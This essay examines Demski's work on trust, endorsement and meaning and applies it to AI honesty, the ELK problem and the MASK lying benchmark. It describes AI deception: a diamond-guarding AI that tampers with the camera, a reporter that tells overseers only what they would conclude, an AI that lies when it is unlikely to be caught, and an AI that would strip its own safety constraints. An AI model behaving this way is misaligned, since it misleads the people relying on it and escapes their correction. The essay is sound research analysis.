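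Suppose a bet pays Alice 10 if it rains and costs her 28 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 28/38, or about 0.74. Her own probability of rain is 0.4, so if she decides alone, she declines and gets nothing. If Bob decides for her, he accepts whenever he says 75% or more, which is 40% of the time, and she can expect 0.4 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 28) = 0.2. If she hears his forecast and then decides, she accepts only when he says 100%, and can expect 10/15, or about 0.67.

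Ranking by accuracy gives the same order. Alice's expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240 if she keeps her own probability of 0.4. Bob's is 0.1458, and Alice's after hearing Bob is 0.145. She expects Bob to be far more accurate than she is alone, but she can still improve slightly on his estimate, which she couldn't do if she endorsed him exactly.

A cautious forecaster can pass the test of Total Trust much more easily than an overconfident one. A reply under *Local Trust* describes a forecaster who says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. Alice becomes certain of rain when she hears "60%". She would rather bet with the forecaster's numbers than with her own 50%, although she would never adopt them as her own. Bob from the earlier example, who says 95% after glimpses that are right only 80% of the time, fails the test because he would accept bets at odds that his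 eyesight doesn't justify.

### Would Total Trust give a better theory of meaning?

If we replaced endorsement with Total Trust, Alice would see a representation as being about X when she would rather rely on it than on her current opinion for every decision that depends on X. She would no longer have to be willing to adopt it as her own. This is an improvement in one respect, since it would be strange if Bob's "75%" weren't about rain just because the right number was 70%.

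The change is also smaller than it looks. Suppose Alice learns only whether Bob would take a given bet on rain. If she would then make the same choice as he would, she control-endorses his choice. For a single event such as rain, totally trusting Bob is equivalent to control-endorsing his choices on every simple bet, whatever the odds. Alice disagrees with him only when she hears his exact probability, which gives her more information than his choice did. Demski could therefore keep his framework and ask for endorsement of choices between bets instead of endorsement of the reported probability.

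Total Trust would give Demski a less precise account of what a signal means, however. Suppose the tree's narrow rings make a drought 80% probable, and Alice's probability without looking is 30%. Endorsement then allows only one translation of a narrow ring, "drought, 0.8", while Total Trust allows any number from 0.3 to 0.8. Total Trust also admits everything that endorsement does, including the tree, so the need for some limit on translation is more pressing.

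Both tests are also too strict to be requirements for meaning. The overconfident Bob who says "95% heads" is wrong about how much he knows, but he is surely talking about the coin. Demski can have Alice judge Bob from a viewpoint where she knows less, but knowing less about the coin would not raise Bob's reliability from 80% to 95%. Whether Bob means something seems separate from whether Alice should rely on him, and Total Trust is better suited to the second question.

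### Trusting someone with your own goals

Alice's preference for using Bob's probabilities doesn't show what Bob would do with the power to act. The theorems about Total Trust justify Alice in handing decisions to Bob only because they assume that his choices will serve her preferences. With "absolute" endorsement, Alice drops that assumption and judges Bob's actual choices by her own utility function.

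Demski speculates that endorsement has some connection to corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction by people. If Alice, an AI, absolutely endorses the actions of Bob, a human, she should be content to let him modify her source code. The obvious weakness is that an AI would stop endorsing its programmers' changes if it thought it knew better than they did how it should be designed, just as Alice stops endorsing Bob's chess moves once she can see better ones. People would most want the AI to accept their changes in exactly that situation.

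*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it is rational to delegate to an AI whose values may differ from yours. This depends on how well its values match yours, how accurate its beliefs are, and which acts are available to it. Trusting an agent with any problem whatever requires near-perfect alignment of values and total trust in its beliefs, but trusting it in a particular context requires much less. Suppose Alice would pick the right one of two treatments half the time. In four cases out of five, a clinic tries to pick the right treatment and succeeds 90% of the time. In the remaining fifth of cases, it picks whichever treatment earns it more, which is right half the time. The clinic is therefore right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases, so Alice should let it choose her treatment, though she shouldn't let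 it write her will. Letting someone rewrite your source code is about as close as you can get to trusting them with any problem whatever, so corrigibility through absolute endorsement would require near-perfect alignment of values and total trust in their beliefs.

People can also endorse things that don't deserve endorsement. Demski calls the quality of deserving it *legitimacy*, a term he takes from another researcher's essays on how AI might change human values. He says legitimacy relates to endorsement as goodness relates to utility. A utility function can describe any agent's preferences, while goodness is what we actually care about. A way of reasoning is legitimate if it tends reliably toward the truth, as correct proofs and well-conducted science do. Taking a pill that makes you want to murder people is not a legitimate way to change your mind, even if you will be glad afterward that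 you took it. Demski thinks some drugs alter people's reasoning legitimately and others don't.

Present consent isn't a perfect guide either. A child forced to do mathematics homework may come to love mathematics and be grateful. Demski allows that some changes may be right even though we would never consent to them, and not just right in our altered opinion. We can't use his account of legitimate reasoning to recognize these changes, because it appeals to truth, and it isn't clear what truth the child gets closer to by coming to love mathematics.

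Demski rejects the idea that an AI should aim at legitimacy and overrule consent where the two conflict. He thinks legitimacy may in some sense be the better target, but in practice we can aim an AI only at particular kinds of endorsement and hope that these come close to legitimacy. Anyone who built a superintelligent AI to override people's endorsement in selected cases would be imposing a private guess about legitimate values on everyone else, which Demski calls bad behavior.

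### When does an agent trust its successors?

Demski's later research defines trust differently. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity and a specified range of modifications. The paper doesn't use or cite the 2023 definitions, and the two notions differ. Alice totally trusts Bob's forecasts, but given the chance she would adjust him to say 70% where he now says 75%. Absolute endorsement is closer to the 2025 definition. If Alice always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and absolutely endorses Bob's choice, then she expects to gain nothing by overriding it, though she might still want to give him better information.

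The paper focuses mainly on agents that can modify themselves. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an earlier statement of his research plans, Demski explains that tiling matters even if nobody intends to let an AI modify itself, because if the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, we are in effect fighting it. Demski and his colleagues eventually want to apply the same theory to people trusting AI systems, and to AI systems trusting people enough not to interfere when people correct them.

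Ordinary decision theories don't tile. Imagine a perfect predictor who flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, that agent would have wanted to rewire itself to pay, whereas an updateless agent would pay without being rewired.

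The paper proves theorems about two versions of updateless decision theory. One, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once. It never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's value depends only on outward behavior. The proof is short. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without the modification, and by fairness the counterpart is just as good. But UDT 1.1 settles everything in advance in a single calculation, so there is no second agent to trust. Demski and his coauthors want a theorem in which one agent trusts another without being able to predict its choices, as with the friend driving to the airport.

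UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is closer to that, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you will press a red or a green button twice, with your memory of the first press erased. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If you think there is less than a 1/3 chance that your other press is green, red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green twice pays the most. The second theorem assumes that such cases don't arise and shows that UDT 1.0 then doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The authors admit that this amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

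Their third theorem is more informative. In it, the agent knows that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule but not which actions the rule will select. This theorem requires more assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger others, and the agent must still be free of coordination problems. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which the authors compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. A fourth theorem, in an appendix, varies the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that builds on the paper, tries to replace the assumption that the agent knows how good its choice will be with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns, but this requires other conditions.

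Demski describes his next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*, which treats self-modifications as a special class of action whose effects are certain. In the later paper, the agent may think that any action has some chance of disrupting its computation.

Since then he has moved closer to the idea the commenter urged on him. In *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the research training program MATS, he writes that perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him. He now models trust between two *logical inductors*. These are idealized reasoners with limited computing power whose probabilities improve over time, so that no simple betting strategy can keep exploiting them. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI. He asks when the first should trust the second.

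Demski reports in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) that he and Anson Berns have translated the theorems of *Deference Done Better* into this setting to provide a criterion of trustworthiness. AI systems did much of the mathematics and checked it in the proof language Lean. Demski treats the results as provisional because he has several times found large gaps between a claim in English and the statement that Lean had verified. He also notes that the model ignores updatelessness, which was central to the earlier theorems, and self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of a bank run that starts one. The model also deals only with what an AI should aim at, so it leaves open whether a trained system would have that aim.

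## What does the theory say about an AI's answers and their honesty?

A person who says "the bridge is safe" has usually looked at the bridge, or heard from someone who has. A language model that outputs the same sentence learned to write through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its score on some target. If a sentence means what the process behind it optimized it to represent, the meaning of the model's sentence should depend on that target. Demski doesn't work through such a case, so what follows applies his theory to three possible targets.

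### One sentence and three kinds of training

The first target is to match human text. The model sees part of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the algorithm raises the probability of the token that came next. If the passage comes from an engineer's report that declares a bridge safe, the model scores well for predicting "safe" even if the engineer was wrong. Training fits the model's sentences to what people write, so if the model's own optimization gives "the bridge is safe" any meaning, that meaning concerns the likely wording of a report.

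The second target is a rater's approval. People rank the model's outputs, another model learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes the language model toward outputs predicted to rank highly. This process selects sentences for their effect on a reader, which is also how Demski's liar chooses words, though the model needn't wish to deceive.

The third target is to be correct. Suppose engineers load-test each bridge after the model gives its verdict, and reward the model only if the verdict was right. Training then optimizes the sentence to match the bridge's actual condition, so the sentence means that the bridge is safe.

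English speakers maintain a meaning for "the bridge is safe" regardless of what a model is trained to do. If the bridge is about to collapse, all three models' output is false. The first two borrow the sentence's meaning from English speakers, as the liar does, while the third also gives it that meaning through its own optimization.

Demski's formal test is less decisive. Suppose 80 of 100 bridges are sound, and a rater spots 5 of the 20 unsound ones but takes the other 15 to be sound. A model that has learned to match the rater perfectly outputs "safe" for 95 bridges. Alice, who knows these figures, gives a probability of 80/95, or about 0.84, that a bridge is sound when she sees "safe". If she reads "safe" as expressing certainty, she endorses the model about the rater's opinion but not about the bridge. If she only has to guess "sound" or "unsound", she would copy the model's answer every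 time, so she also endorses its guesses about the bridge. To tell whether the answers are about the rater's opinion or the bridge, she has to look at the 15 unsound bridges that the rater takes to be sound. For those bridges, she would follow a model that had learned to be correct over one that had learned to please the rater.

The nearest published argument is in Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They hold that predicting tokens can't by itself give a model's outputs a standard of correctness that depends on the world, but that training on human feedback can, because the raters are instructed to prefer truthful outputs. On their account, a model trained this way that outputs a falsehood fails at one of its functions and so misrepresents the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to locate a suitable function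 in the first stage of training.

The step from feedback to truth is doubtful, though, because raters reward what they *take* to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that something can have a function and still often fail at it, as when prey animals react to predators that aren't there. But for the 15 deceptive bridges, the training goes beyond tolerating failure and penalizes the model for the right answer.

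### Does chatbot output mean anything?

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend the idea that a chatbot can borrow meaning from a community, which some philosophers would reject. They consider three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer intends to communicate something, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim, for people as well as chatbots. For example, someone who intends to say "cats" but slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, because "rats" meant rats even though the speaker never intended to use the word.

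On their account, a word carries its conventional meaning if the process that selected it has the right causal history. Chatbots learn words from text by people who used them meaningfully, so their outputs have meaning too, much as a chess program's outputs count as chess moves. Critics of chatbots need this conclusion, because they can call a reply false only if it meant something. For example, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether it was actually reading her essays, it replied that it was, "every word", though it was not.

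In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the second claim but reject the first. They argue that when someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. A language model has no such intention, so in their view nothing determines which it means. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence.

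One of their arguments is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true at most of the model's input. As Stone and Stojnić explain, later stages use the surrounding words to compute a new list for each occurrence, and there is good evidence that these lists distinguish a word's senses.

Another of their arguments, which is harder to answer, involves a community whose language has the same syntax and statistical patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its text would plausibly end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings would make no difference to what it learned. Demski's theory suggests that this argument works only against a model that has learned just to match text. If "safe" meant *unsafe* in that community, training a model against load tests would reward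 the opposite verdicts, so the meanings would affect what it learned.

Demski agrees with Stone and Stojnić that a chatbot can output a false sentence without intending anything. Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of what the chatbot itself means, while in Demski's theory the answer depends on its training. But we can't learn what the chatbot knows from either account of its words, and we need that to judge whether it is honest.

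### Reporting what the system knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed this as a research problem, now usually called ELK. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward. The AI searches through many such series and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would like best.

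Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is getting it to report the tampering. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them.

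The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an additional part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on easy cases, where they know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart:

- The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is on the pedestal.
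- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The human simulator and the translator give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, but their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center to its original report, describes two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. Training may even favor the simulator, because if people label some of the easy cases wrongly, it reproduces their mistakes and the translator doesn't.

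In every correctly labeled training case, the diamond's location matched the human verdict, so the training history doesn't show which of them the answers are about. This is a problem for a theory that finds meaning in optimization. Philosophers had the same trouble deciding whether the frog's eye signals food or something small and dark. Demski could look at how the finished reporter arrives at its answers, since only the translator consults what the predictor knows about the diamond. But if people could tell whether a reporter does this, they would already be close to solving ELK.

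Demski worked on ELK for a couple of weeks and published his notes as *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), a year before he announced his conversion to teleosemantics. He thinks the central problem in ELK is how to ascribe meaning, and he notes that the original report never defines "knowledge". He tries out the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, under which you know something if it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true.

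Demski reads the "would" in Nozick's test in terms of conditional probability. Suppose the predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and knows that nothing will interfere with the rest. If someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on a counterfactual reading of the test, it never knew that the domino would fall. Conditional probability avoids this result. For ELK, the definition then reduces to a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. The correlation has to hold after deployment as well as during training, and the human simulator doesn't guarantee that.

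The signalling account treats meaning as correlation, and Demski acknowledges that this ties a statement to probabilities instead of a specific content. In *Teleosemantics!* he still suggests that in ELK we may care about raw information more than what anyone intended a symbol to mean. This seems right, since nobody shaped the predictor's internal state to tell people about a hacked camera, yet the state contains that information and the diamond's owner wants it.

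One proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* for eliciting what a predictor knows is that the reporter should give the probability an ideal human reasoner would assign after examining the full record of the predictor's computation. Any better method that people could rationally come to trust would already be part of that reasoning. But Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, because if people knew how to read the record, they would do so.

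Demski also considers rewarding reporters for telling a consistent story, including about what would happen if some fact were different. To answer such questions, the reporter has to alter the predictor and read off the results. Demski found that a bad reporter can cheat by using one section of the predictor as a notepad, writing the hypothetical fact there, and simulating a human who accepts it. His later view gives another reason for caution, because rewards for consistency encourage reporters to shape a whole set of answers to present a coherent picture. In *Teleosemantics!* he says that this falls short of ideal honesty and that each answer should be optimized for accuracy separately.

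### Why would a goal-directed speaker be accurate?

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski describes ELK as part of the larger question of how to bring AIs into our linguistic community. Members of that community root out lies by people, and to do the same with AIs, they need to be able to tell whether an AI is being honest. Members also exchange reasons for their beliefs and actions, and Demski thinks that letting AIs take part in that exchange too might be a useful way to think about alignment.

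An AI that pursues goals might never aim at accuracy if it always chooses what to say for the consequences. Demski connects this with the familiar worry that a highly capable AI would deceive people whenever deception suited its goals. He argues that accuracy can be a stable subgoal for human speakers. The same argument applies to any agent with goals, but he claims it holds only in specific circumstances. People are honest much more often than a simple calculation of consequences would predict, but they also often deceive when they can get away with it, so Demski isn't reassured by proposals to raise an AI like a human child.

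The subgoal's robustness depends on those circumstances. Suppose a lie gains an AI 5 units of whatever it wants, and being discovered loses it 100. Lying then benefits the AI on average if the chance of discovery is below 5%. Where people can easily check, the AI does better by aiming at accuracy, but when it tampers with a camera in a way that nobody can detect, the chance of discovery is close to zero. An AI that keeps recalculating whether accuracy serves its goals would therefore drop the subgoal in just the cases that ELK is about. Demski's reply shows that a goal-directed speaker can mean something by its words. But to be honest when nobody can check, the speaker would have to care about accuracy for its own sake, or stick to it without recalculating.

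### Could a change of description expose a hidden belief?

When Alice redescribes a controller, such as the thermostat, as a selector, the controller's beliefs become part of its utility function. Demski suspects that a system we can understand as a selector is easier to trust, and he asks whether redescribing a controller this way could reveal knowledge it is hiding.

In the guarded diamond example, suppose the system can either lock the door or feed the camera a recording, and its goal is for the camera to show the diamond. As a selector, it scores each option by the probability that the diamond will appear on camera and picks the higher-scoring one. Suppose locking the door scores 0.90 and the recording scores 0.99. These scores depend on the system's beliefs, but we can't recover those beliefs from the scores. The 0.99 could be the probability that the diamond is in place and visible,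 or it could be the sum of a 0.30 probability of that and a 0.69 probability that the diamond is gone and the camera shows it anyway.

To find out which, Alice has to know how the system calculated the score, so she must already understand how it selects. Demski gives no method for this. Christiano and colleagues already describe the system as a selector that ranks plans by their predicted footage, and the predictor's beliefs are part of that ranking. The ELK problem still arises because nobody can read the predictor's beliefs.

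A further limit, which redescription doesn't remove, is that endorsement depends on Alice's own probabilities, so she can endorse someone who has deceived her. Suppose a reporter has answered a thousand checkable questions correctly, and Alice is confident that it is a direct translator. When it tells her that the diamond is safe, she adopts the answer. If it is actually a human simulator, she has endorsed a source that fails whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a human. Total Trust doesn't help, since it also depends on what Alice expects. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski accepts that Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, and that she misjudges him if hers are mistaken. His definition therefore describes what it means for Alice to regard an answer as accurate, and she needs other evidence that it is accurate.

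### Experiments on AI lies

Some researchers have tried to measure honesty without settling what meaning is. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They did so because many tests of "honesty" only check whether a model's answers are true, so a model with more knowledge would look more honest.

Their test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement that the truth would undermine. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The test counts an answer given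 under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and counts a false belief as an inaccuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. A comparison across 27 of the models is more informative. Those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings are identical) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

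The headline score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model doesn't lose points for dodging the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was openly honest more than 46% of the time, so Claude evaded the question, refused, or had no stable belief in at least 27% of cases. The automatic scoring matched human labels in only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

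The benchmark doesn't test Demski's theory. Ren and colleagues define a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure, and a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. They build the intention into the scenarios rather than checking for it. In one of the six kinds of scenario, they also assume the belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of making models more honest, explains that the prompt in these scenarios gives the model the facts privately, so the researchers ask no neutral question.

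The test finds out what a model believes by asking it, so a human simulator could get a perfect score. When asked neutrally whether the diamond is safe, it would say what a person would conclude from the footage. If it gave the same answer under pressure, it would count as honest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), an earlier experiment, instead trained models to make systematic errors and searched their internal activity for patterns that still tracked the truth. This treats knowledge as information that someone can extract, whatever the model outputs, which is close to what Demski thought might matter in ELK. But researchers can confirm that a pattern tracks the truth only where they know the truth themselves, so they too have to hope that what works in the easy cases also works in the hard ones.
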